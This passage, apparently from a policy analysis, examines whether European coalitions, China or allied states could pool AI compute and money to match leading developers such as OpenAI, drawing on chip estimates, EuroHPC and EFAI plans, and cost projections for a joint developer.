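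The winners will have up to 18 months to start operating and up to 12 more to expand. If they sign contracts in 2027, the first phase would start in the second half of 2028 or later, and the second phase would probably start in 2029. OpenAI's plans imply roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2027. The first phase would equal about 1 per cent of that, and the complete programme about 3 per cent.

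Even so, one large site would have as many H100e as the cluster in the Grok 4 example. It could train a model of that size in about five months if it did nothing else. But the gigafactories are supposed to serve start-ups, universities, manufacturers and public authorities, and the companies that build them will want to sell computing time. Public money may cover at most 35 per cent of the investment, according to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*. If governments got the same share of the compute, they could use 35,000 of 100,000 H100e, and the Grok 4 run would take almost 14 months.

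The chips will mostly come from American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to ease access to their hardware. EuroHPC requires European control of each site's lead organisation and wants operating data to stay in the EU under European law. These conditions protect users from some foreign interference but don't create another source of chips. A Commission official acknowledged that American suppliers such as Nvidia are everywhere, and suggested that other suppliers might contribute when the sites upgrade.

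Members of the European Parliament and people in the industry have also asked whether European AI companies will need this much compute. The official replied that demand already fills the existing machines. That is weak evidence that customers will pay, because the AI factories offer small companies free support. An earlier, informal call attracted 77 proposals, which is somewhat better evidence that companies see a business in it, though the proposals didn't commit anyone to invest.

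### A gigafactory in several countries

In November 2026 Nordic and Baltic partners put forward a bid to spread one gigafactory over several countries. All six EU members in the region have signed the purchasing agreement. Denmark and Finland are competing for the medium sites, so the bid presumably belongs in that group.

EuroHPC allows federated bids under fairly strict conditions. Each country can have one site, and at least one must be as large as a gigafactory by itself. The sites must also share the same management and business model and work as a single technical system. Small countries can therefore take part, but several small sites can't replace the large one that a joint training run needs.

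This would be closer to real pooling than a network where each country runs its own machine, since a single management could decide what each site does. It could also be harder to set up, because the partners would have to agree on who gets the largest site, and each government would have to commit some of its money to chips in another country.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes it as pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory. EFAI is the closest any group of allied states has come to a joint AI developer, because the laboratory would have its own researchers and decide how to divide the compute among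 their projects.

The plan would create a consortium and a laboratory, according to the news site Libnanews. The states would pool their computing capacity in the consortium, which would run shared digital infrastructure and be open to other countries. The consortium would own the laboratory, a non-profit company that would hire researchers and choose projects. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research areas and the rules for allocating public compute. If those rules are loose enough, the laboratory could move chips between projects without needing permission from the seven governments.

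The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at over €1 billion, of which private partners account for €800 million over five years. The founding partners include the chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the IT division of the German retail group Schwarz. The private contribution is partly compute and engineering help, as the Polish newspaper Super Express also reports, and the founders haven't disclosed how much will be cash. Even if the €800 million were all cash, it would come to €160 million a year, about 2 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025.

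The seven governments are also studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Dividing by the number of hours in a year gives the number of chips that would be running all the time:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

If these are H100-class chips, they equal about 0.7 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If they are all Blackwell chips, they equal about 28,500 H100e, or 1.6 per cent of the fleet. Providing 100 million hours would take the whole of JUPITER for 174 days a year.

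With 11,400 H100s, training Grok 4 would take about three and a half years, while the final run for Kimi K2.5 would take 15 days. Both figures assume the laboratory can use all the chips together. The founders haven't said which sites will provide the hours or how the countries will divide them. Libnanews points out that the usefulness of the hours depends partly on whether enough chips are available in one place.

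If the governments made the public offer of 500 million hours over five years, it would be worth $1.37 billion, or about €1.2 billion, at $2.74 an hour. The announced total of "over €1 billion" seems to leave less than that after the private €800 million. Either the total leaves out most of these hours or the founders value them well below the market price.

The laboratory's founders want to study new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific research and world models, which predict how a physical scene will change after an action. They don't aim to match today's chatbots. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says the lab will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Both descriptions can be right if a new method eventually leads to a competitive model. An earlier plan for a non-profit "European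 Frontier AI initiative", which may be the same project, listed reinforcement learning and AI agents among its priorities, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*.

Research on new methods is a reasonable use for a budget of this size, since 11,400 chips can run many experiments but are far too few to match OpenAI's largest training runs. A successful method could then move to a larger cluster, perhaps one of the gigafactories. EFAI's founders favour open science but also hope to create companies from the results, and they haven't decided which licences will apply to its models. If the laboratory publishes everything, OpenAI could use a new method as soon as any European company.

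EFAI plans to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Before then it has to appoint its leaders, set up both bodies and reserve the compute, and each country has to complete its own approval process.

### Looser forms of cooperation

Nineteen EU members have signed a manifesto for a further project, IPCEI-AI, which Germany coordinates. It would connect AI services, data and computing across countries, mainly for industry, according to Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata*. Its main purpose isn't to finance a European language model that competes with those of big technology companies. At the summit where EFAI began, Mistral and ASML also promised to develop European computing capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), but that would be a private project.

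Argonne National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, launched the Trillion Parameter Consortium in 2023 with supercomputing centres, universities and companies from North America, Europe and Asia. Its members cooperate on large models for science and share methods, data and experience. Each centre still decides who uses its machines, so the consortium has no common pool of chips.

Some useful forms of sharing need little compute. Swiss institutions trained the Apertus model in Switzerland, for example, and the AI labs and cloud providers that Taylor and Tan describe lend capacity to run it for users. If one provider leaves, others can take over. But this capacity doesn't include the large block of chips needed to train a successor.

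Asian and Gulf states don't seem to have a comparable programme for pooling public compute across borders. They have mostly built national clusters or hosted sites for foreign companies. The Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, for example, is a partnership between the Emirati company G42 and American firms including OpenAI, so it adds to the compute of a leading AI developer.

The table compares the programmes with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding the rows together would count some machines twice, because EUROPA uses EuroHPC's machines and EFAI may too. Of the European entries with a compute figure, only EuroHPC's existing machines were running in 2026.

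| Programme | Who decides on use | Compute (H100e) | Compared with OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | EuroHPC and German operators | 24,000 | 1.4% | Running |
| All 12 EuroHPC machines | EuroHPC and host countries | at most 288,000 | at most 17% | Deployed |
| LUMI-AI | EuroHPC and host countries | about 11,000, estimated from its price | 0.6% | Contract signed, due in 2027 |
| EUROPA's public award | Domyn's consortium | at most 7,200 | at most 0.4% | Awarded for one year |
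| Gigafactories, phase one | Site operators and public buyers | 220,000 | 13% | About €1 billion of EU money firm |
| Gigafactories, phase two | Site operators and public buyers | 600,000 in total | 34% | Depends on the next EU budget |
| EFAI's public compute | The joint laboratory | about 11,400 | 0.7% | Under study |
| Apertus | Each lender | unknown | – | Running |
| Trillion Parameter Consortium | Each member | no common pool | – | Active since 2023 |
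| IPCEI-AI | Not settled | unknown | – | Manifesto signed |

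## Could China match the leader by pooling its own compute?

China's government could order its companies to pool their compute without consulting other countries, whereas the seven governments behind EFAI must agree with one another before their laboratory gets any chips. China also has its own chip industry and several developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, that have stayed within about half a year of the leaders. It is therefore the closest thing to a full test of whether followers can catch up by combining their resources.

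### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies had obtained chips totalling 2.8 million H100e by about the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
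| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The first three rows add up to 1.8 million H100e inside China, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. A second ChinaTalk author independently estimated how much compute Chinese developers need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million inside China.

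Most legally bought chips are old or deliberately weakened. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after American export rules tightened in 2023, giving it fast memory but only about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed. Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. The H200 would make a bigger difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls it far better for training than any other chip available in China. But customs disputes and American conditions on use have blocked deliveries despite US licences, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*, and the Chinese authorities recommend domestic chips instead.

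Estimates of smuggling can change with one news story. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after reports that executives at Supermicro, an American server maker, had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's median for all smuggling through 2025 is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. Smuggled chips may be hard to keep running in a large cluster because Nvidia doesn't service them.

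Rented chips are the largest item and the hardest to count. Most are in Southeast Asia, including a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. The reader who cited the speech disagreed, and was probably right, because a cluster in Malaysia can train a whole model by itself. The delay matters only if sites in both countries split a training run. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. Rented chips are also less dependable for a national project, since Beijing could order ByteDance to share its machine time but couldn't make a foreign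 owner renew the contract.

### What Chinese chipmakers produce

Huawei, the telecoms company that designs the Ascend series of AI chips, accounts for about three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI compute in China. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100e, half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100e, so Huawei's would be less than 4 per cent of that, or 6 per cent on the estimates most favourable to Huawei.

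The other Chinese designers are much smaller. By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had sold 70,500 H100e, Cambricon 44,000, Hygon 26,600 and Baidu's Kunlunxin 25,800. Five smaller firms bring the total to 204,000. Some of these counts stop in mid-2025, so they are probably a little low. If these firms keep the same share, all Chinese chipmakers will add roughly 1.1 million H100e in 2026.

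Much of Huawei's output that year depends on either memory that China doesn't make or memory other than HBM. The next table shows Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips, with each type converted to H100e by its rated speed.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
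| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about a seventh of the total uses Chinese HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of inference where a model processes its input, which needs less data from memory than generating an answer does. This makes sensible use of the available memory, but it leaves the chip less flexible than one would expect from its H100e figure.

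### What holds production back

Chinese factories can't buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, uses the older deep-ultraviolet method and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because Chinese-made EUV machines probably won't be ready before then.

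SMIC also has to throw away many of the chips it prints. A single defect can ruin a chip, so large chips fail more often than small ones. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the share of working chips is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of AI chips measuring 800 square millimetres would. Huawei reduced the size of its processor pieces from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. By this formula, the share that works would rise from 18 to 35 per cent, though SMIC's real defect rate may be quite different. The cost of smaller pieces is less computing power in each chip.

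Even with these losses, SMIC can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. Huawei's tightest limit is HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

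The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to replace those imports. SemiAnalysis expects it to raise the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM alone, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. The gap has two parts, which multiply:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large.
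- In 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output is about 100 times as large.

More memory would therefore help Huawei less and less unless its chips also improved. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, for over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be a large amount for one national project, but Nvidia should make nearly 100 million as early as 2028.

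Software problems reduce the performance developers get from Huawei's chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek researchers found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 77 per cent of the H100's. The software could improve fairly quickly, because export controls push Chinese developers to use Ascend chips and every fault they report helps Huawei fix it. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way by working with leading American developers.

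### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips through optical links, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 Blackwell chips. At rated speeds, the Huawei system provides about 295 H100e of compute and the Nvidia rack about 180. Huawei had deployed over 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

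Huawei's systems use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same computing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system. If that system is the 72-chip rack, Huawei needs about 2.4 times as much power for the same computing. A million H100 equivalents would need at least 1.3 gigawatts with CloudMatrix systems or 0.55 gigawatts with Nvidia racks, not counting cooling.

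Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. Huawei can't let every chip in a system that large exchange data with every other at full speed, which Nvidia's chips can do within a rack. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and transfers are slower between chips that are further apart. The system could work well if software keeps most communication between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to check this.

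Huawei says it will soon be able to build even larger clusters, linking up to 100,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. A cluster of that size using the 950DT would equal about 50,000 H100e. The next generation, due in early 2027, should roughly double the speed of each chip, so one cluster could match the 100,000 H100e in the Grok 4 example. It is less certain that developers could complete a long training run on it, given DeepSeek's experience with R2.

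### What a merger would give

ChinaTalk doesn't break down its total for China by developer, so any estimate for a merged Chinese project depends on the share of China's compute it is assumed to get. The table uses about half. For comparison, the five leading American developers together used 38 to 51 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025.

| Compute in the merged project | H100e | Compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million |
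|---|---|---|
| Half of all Chinese compute | 1.4 million (0.9–2.4 million) | 80% (52–138%) |
| Half of the chips inside China | 0.9 million (0.6–1.5 million) | 52% (33–87%) |
| All Chinese compute | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 161% (103–276%) |

The range for chips inside China comes from adding the low ends and the high ends of three separate ranges, so it is probably too wide. OpenAI's figure could also be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. The medians somewhat overstate China's usable compute because they include chips that weren't running yet. If 80 per cent were running, half of all Chinese compute would be 1.1 million H100e, or 64 per cent of OpenAI's. Poor software and the difficulty of running one project on Ascends and several generations of Nvidia chips would lower that further.

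A merged project could still have matched a leading model once. It would have had around ten times as much compute as the Grok 4 cluster, and Chinese developers are already good at training strong models with far less. If it had used all its compute for research, it would have exceeded OpenAI's research compute of roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents. But the merged companies, like OpenAI, would also have needed compute to serve customers.

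Keeping pace would be much harder. If OpenAI's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, in line with its apparent plans, it will have about 5.9 million H100e at the end of 2026. Adding a year of domestic production to China's 2.8 million H100e would bring its total to about 3.9 million. Pooling half of that would give China a third of OpenAI's total, down from 80 per cent a year earlier. To stay at 80 per cent, Chinese companies would need to obtain more than 5 million additional H100e from abroad in one year, over five times what they were renting at the end of 2025.

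A forecast by IDC, a private market-research firm, also suggests slow growth. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports that IDC projects 2,782 exaflops for the whole country in 2028, equal to about 2.8 million H100e. IDC expected only 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025, well below the figure in the government speech, so its 2028 projection is probably too low as well. Even double that projection would be little more than a quarter of the 20 million H100e that OpenAI's plans imply for the end of 2027.

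### The "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which China pools its compute. In mid-2026, Chinese leaders become alarmed that the country is falling behind and begin to nationalise AI research. Companies first share only ideas. By the end of the year they also share models and divide work between their data centres, with one site training a new model while others produce data or run experiments. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by a company called DeepCent. The government builds the collective a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and almost half of China's AI compute goes to it.

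Several of the scenario's technical assumptions were close to what happened.

| Scenario, mid-2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| China has 12% of the world's AI compute | 10% from customs records, 14% by ChinaTalk's count |
| Chinese chips are about three years behind | Three to four years, according to Epoch AI |
| The best Chinese developer is six months behind | Three to nine months, depending on the measure |
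| Companies start to merge their research | Leading developers still build and train separately |

The size of the project looks less realistic. The AI Futures Project's shorter version of *AI 2027* gives the central site 10 per cent of the world's compute, about as much as one top American developer. OpenAI did have roughly that share at the end of 2025. But 10 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by then is 2 million, so the site would have needed slightly more than all the AI compute inside China.

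Critics also faulted *AI 2027* for ignoring Chinese chip production in its compute forecast. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that, leaving cost aside, Huawei's systems could in principle rival Nvidia's for both training and inference within one to three years. That argument is reasonable for a single system, but Huawei makes too few chips to change *AI 2027*'s forecast much.

The merger could still happen later than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. At that pace, events that *AI 2027* placed 15 months after its April 2025 release would happen after about 23 months, in early 2027. However, this figure mostly measures AI progress and investment, so it can't be used to predict when a government will decide to take over an industry.

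### Is China centralising?

Xi Jinping told entrepreneurs and officials near Beijing to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major projects, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Greek site Enikos. In guidelines from October 2026, the Communist Party and the cabinet promised to use the state-led "new nationwide system" to speed up important technologies, as reported in The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. But they also told officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors and threatened to hold them responsible for large losses. That might reduce duplicate projects, but it could also make officials reluctant to commit heavily to a single project.

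Some of the government's actions would make a later merger easier. It has set up a state company, backed by state telecoms and power companies, to pool data, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026) reports that a plan by three government agencies calls for faster networks within and between computing centres. Faster links would help several sites train one model, but they would be just as useful to companies running separate projects.

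The government is also tightening its control over what developers do with their models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a draft rule that would restrict exports of some of the largest models, including those with at least 2 trillion parameters trained on sensitive data. The rule would exempt open-source technology that is already public. It would give Beijing more influence over Moonshot and Alibaba without combining their chips or staff.

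The way China distributes support suggests that it would rather have many AI users than one giant developer. At the technology park Xi visited, the city offers free compute worth tens of millions of dollars to the hundreds of companies there. Even $50 million would rent only about 2,100 H100s for a year at October's price. *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers* (Chu, 2026) reports that the industry ministry is aiming for a national pool of 3,000 companies that help others apply AI. Chinese leaders also prioritize using AI in factories, hospitals and schools over building a system that matches humans at everything. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls this approach "managed pluralism".

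Chinese developers are still making their own plans for chips and models. Alibaba said in September 2026 that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The site would have about 81,000 H100e of compute, less than 5 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. China's best chips are scarce, so this supply would be an obvious place for Beijing to start if it wanted a single national project, but DeepSeek plans to use the chips to run its own models.

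## Could allied states pay for a joint developer and hold it together?

Unlike Beijing, allied governments would have to negotiate every contribution to a joint project. Most of them own little AI compute, so they would mainly be pooling money they haven't yet agreed to spend. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which a group of 29 researchers led from Oxford published in November 2025, argues that such a project could reach the frontier. In June 2026, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated that a serious attempt would need about $500 billion over four years, and he doubts that anyone will pay it.

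### The Oxford-led blueprint

The *Blueprint* argues that countries that adopt American or Chinese AI come to depend on suppliers who can copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off, while countries that avoid foreign AI fall behind in productivity, science and defence. It compares importing closed models, using open ones, backing a national champion and forming a multinational partnership, and concludes that only the partnership offers both frontier models and independence at a bearable cost.

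Pooling suits training because a model costs the same to train however many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Ten countries could split the cost of training a model, and each could then run its own copies. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because a developer needs a new model every few months and spends far more on experiments than on the final training run.

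The table shows what the *Blueprint* expects the hardware to cost.

| Cost of one | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $480 million | $1.15 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The 2025 figures are Epoch AI's estimates for training Grok 4 and for the hardware of the cluster behind Grok 3. The *Blueprint* projects them forward at past growth rates of 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters. According to its notes, each figure covers a single run or cluster and excludes staff costs, and a leading developer may pay for several runs or clusters a year. The notes also include much higher forecasts from Dario Amodei, who expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected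 clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028.

The cluster figures do look low. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as assumed in the Grok 4 example, a competitive 2027 cluster would cost nearly $60 billion, over five times the *Blueprint*'s figure. The *Blueprint* also projected that five European gigafactories would each have more than 100,000 chips by 2027, but the first will probably open in late 2028 at the earliest, with far fewer chips.

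Members of the partnership could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licensing rights in proportion. They would share a few core sites, fewer than one per member, and leave daily decisions to an appointed leadership. The *Blueprint* argues that even a project that fell short of the frontier would bring researchers home and strengthen domestic AI companies. But it accepts that only frontier-level models would make members less dependent, and for the same reason Leicht thinks a joint project isn't worth doing for anything less.

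### Leicht's $500 billion project

Leicht gives his costs as informed guesses. They add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
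| Electricity, power plants and grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The developer would be a company organised like OpenAI or Anthropic, with founders chosen for their research record. It would absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but not keep their corporate structures, since neither company has reached the frontier. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" with a team of specialists, and the company and the governments would communicate only through the czars. The states would own the shares, roughly as European governments did with Airbus, and could sell some if the company succeeded.

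The two totals differ mainly because they cover different things. The *Blueprint*'s four yearly clusters together cost $40 billion, about a seventh of Leicht's figure for chips and data centres. Leicht's figure includes enough chips for experiments and the project's own coding agents as well as final training runs. His other items add $211 billion, and the *Blueprint* prices none of them. The *Blueprint*'s figures are therefore close to the cost of matching a leader once, while Leicht's cover the cost of continuing to compete.

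His hardware price works out at about $50 billion per gigawatt, which is plausible because it falls between the typical $38 billion and the $60 billion that Jensen Huang gave for the newest systems. The $3 billion allowed for electricity is probably too low, though correcting it would hardly change the total. At Epoch AI's rate, 5.5 gigawatts built up steadily over four years would cost nearly $10 billion to operate.

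### Would 5 to 6 gigawatts be enough?

Leicht's chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, which the project would reach by mid-2030 if it had started when he wrote. Epoch AI mentions outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have that much by the end of 2026. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have less, with 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. Even by its competitor's estimate, Anthropic would pass the project's final size in 2027.

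OpenAI plans to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, at least five times the project's capacity. The project would need less because it would serve few customers at first, and Leicht expects it to have more research compute than a leading developer. But if OpenAI keeps half of its capacity for research, the project would need 15 gigawatts of research compute to match it. At Leicht's price, the hardware for that would cost $750 billion. His $500 billion is therefore enough to keep pace only if the leaders stop growing soon after 2026.

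The project would also be difficult to start. Leicht thinks it might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch, but data centres in most of the countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied take two to three years from approval to running chips. Until then, the project would depend on rented compute and on public supercomputers taken from other users. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, $25 billion would rent about 520,000 H100s for two years, a little over half the compute OpenAI was using for research at the end of 2025.

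This budget would be generous for staying half a year behind the leader, since Chinese developers do that with far less money. But Leicht rejects that aim.

### Could governments find the money?

Half a trillion dollars over four years is $125 billion a year. Brookings cites an estimate that private investment in AI in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, so the coalition would spend a bit less than half as much. The members that Leicht considers most likely, the EU, Canada and Australia, have a combined economy of roughly $25 trillion, so the project would cost them about 0.5 per cent of it each year. If members paid in proportion to their economies, Germany would owe about $100 billion over the four years. Germany set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, so it could afford a sum of that size, though it planned to spend the fund over 12 years.

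Political support is much harder to find than borrowing capacity. In a July 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that probably no treasury would agree to pay its share. The project would have no obvious customers, and the United States could obstruct it. He suggests presenting it as a defence purchase, because governments buy warplanes without expecting a profit.

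Governments have committed only a tiny fraction of Leicht's budget. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany are giving up to C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit trying to develop a safer kind of AI. That is about 0.04 per cent of the budget. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 80 European companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total at the Paris conference in December 2026. That is less than 1 per cent of the budget.

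Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if governments took six months to authorise the budget, the project would cost at least $100 billion more, because chips would be scarcer and the leading developers further ahead. Governments would then have to negotiate again over $600 billion, and by the time they agreed, the price might be near $1 trillion. If he is right, a coalition that sets its budget by ordinary negotiation may never agree on a large enough sum.

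Several proposals would be easier to finance than a full joint developer. Taylor and Tan, writing in the Taipei Times, propose a joint laboratory that would only do pre-training and would release its base models openly. Companies such as Mistral and Cohere could then move up to 70 per cent of their pre-training money to later training and products. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU lead a group of states in joint research on alternative methods, for example in robotics. Brookings prefers an even narrower effort in industrial AI, where American suppliers are less dominant. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers should instead compete at putting frontier AI to use in their economies. A country that chose any of these options would still need somebody else's frontier model or have to manage without one.

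### Hiring the researchers

The *Blueprint* gives an optimistic view of staffing because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It suggests that member states could "call home" many of them.

That number is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from Google Scholar's list, on 25 October 2025, of the most-cited people who list machine learning as their field. A researcher counts if either condition is true, so someone who left India as a student and has worked in California for thirty years would count among the 87. It would be more useful to know how many of them already work outside the two countries, but the *Blueprint* doesn't say. About 79 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States and China, so researchers from elsewhere would make up most of such a list even if talent were spread evenly. Many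 of these researchers also come from countries that might never join the coalition.

Citations also measure influence over a whole career and favour older academics. A joint developer would need people who have recently trained very large models, and many of these people publish little because their employers keep the methods secret. Still, the count shows that people born outside the two dominant countries also do leading research, and some of those who left their home countries might return for the right offer.

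Leicht wants the joint developer to hire most of its staff from the leading developers. These researchers would bring their knowledge of what works, which he calls a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. Californian law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, though taking code or documents would be illegal. He thinks this approach may soon stop working, because the leading developers increasingly keep their teams separate and rely on AI agents, so each employee knows less of the whole method.

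His plan has three groups of employees:

- About seven founders would share $2.5 billion, or more than $350 million each.
- Around 150 senior researchers would cost $10 billion.
- A technical staff of about 3,000 would cost perhaps $40 billion, or $3.3 million a year each.

Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares they lose by leaving their current employers. Technical staff are so expensive because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. Leicht admits that he is speculating. He expects senior researchers to earn $5 million to $8 million a year, but that comes to $3 billion to $4.8 billion for 150 people over four years, not $10 billion, so staff might cost less than he says.

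High pay may not be enough, and it hadn't brought Meta level with the leaders by May 2026. Leicht and the *Blueprint* both say a public mission would help with recruitment. The *Blueprint* cites researchers' unease about secretive companies, while Leicht would first recruit a few respected leaders and let them persuade others. LawZero will be a small test of this, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the most prominent AI researchers and co-wrote the *Blueprint*. But the joint project would need thousands of people within a year or two, and many would be leaving companies with better models and more compute.

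### Who would join, and who would leave?

Leicht's possible members have different things to offer. The EU has by far the largest economy, and would pay over four-fifths of the bill if members paid according to the size of their economies. Canada and Britain have researchers. Japan and South Korea make chip equipment and memory. Australia, Canada and Norway have room and energy for data centres. A larger group would have more money and bargaining power, but also more governments that might drop out.

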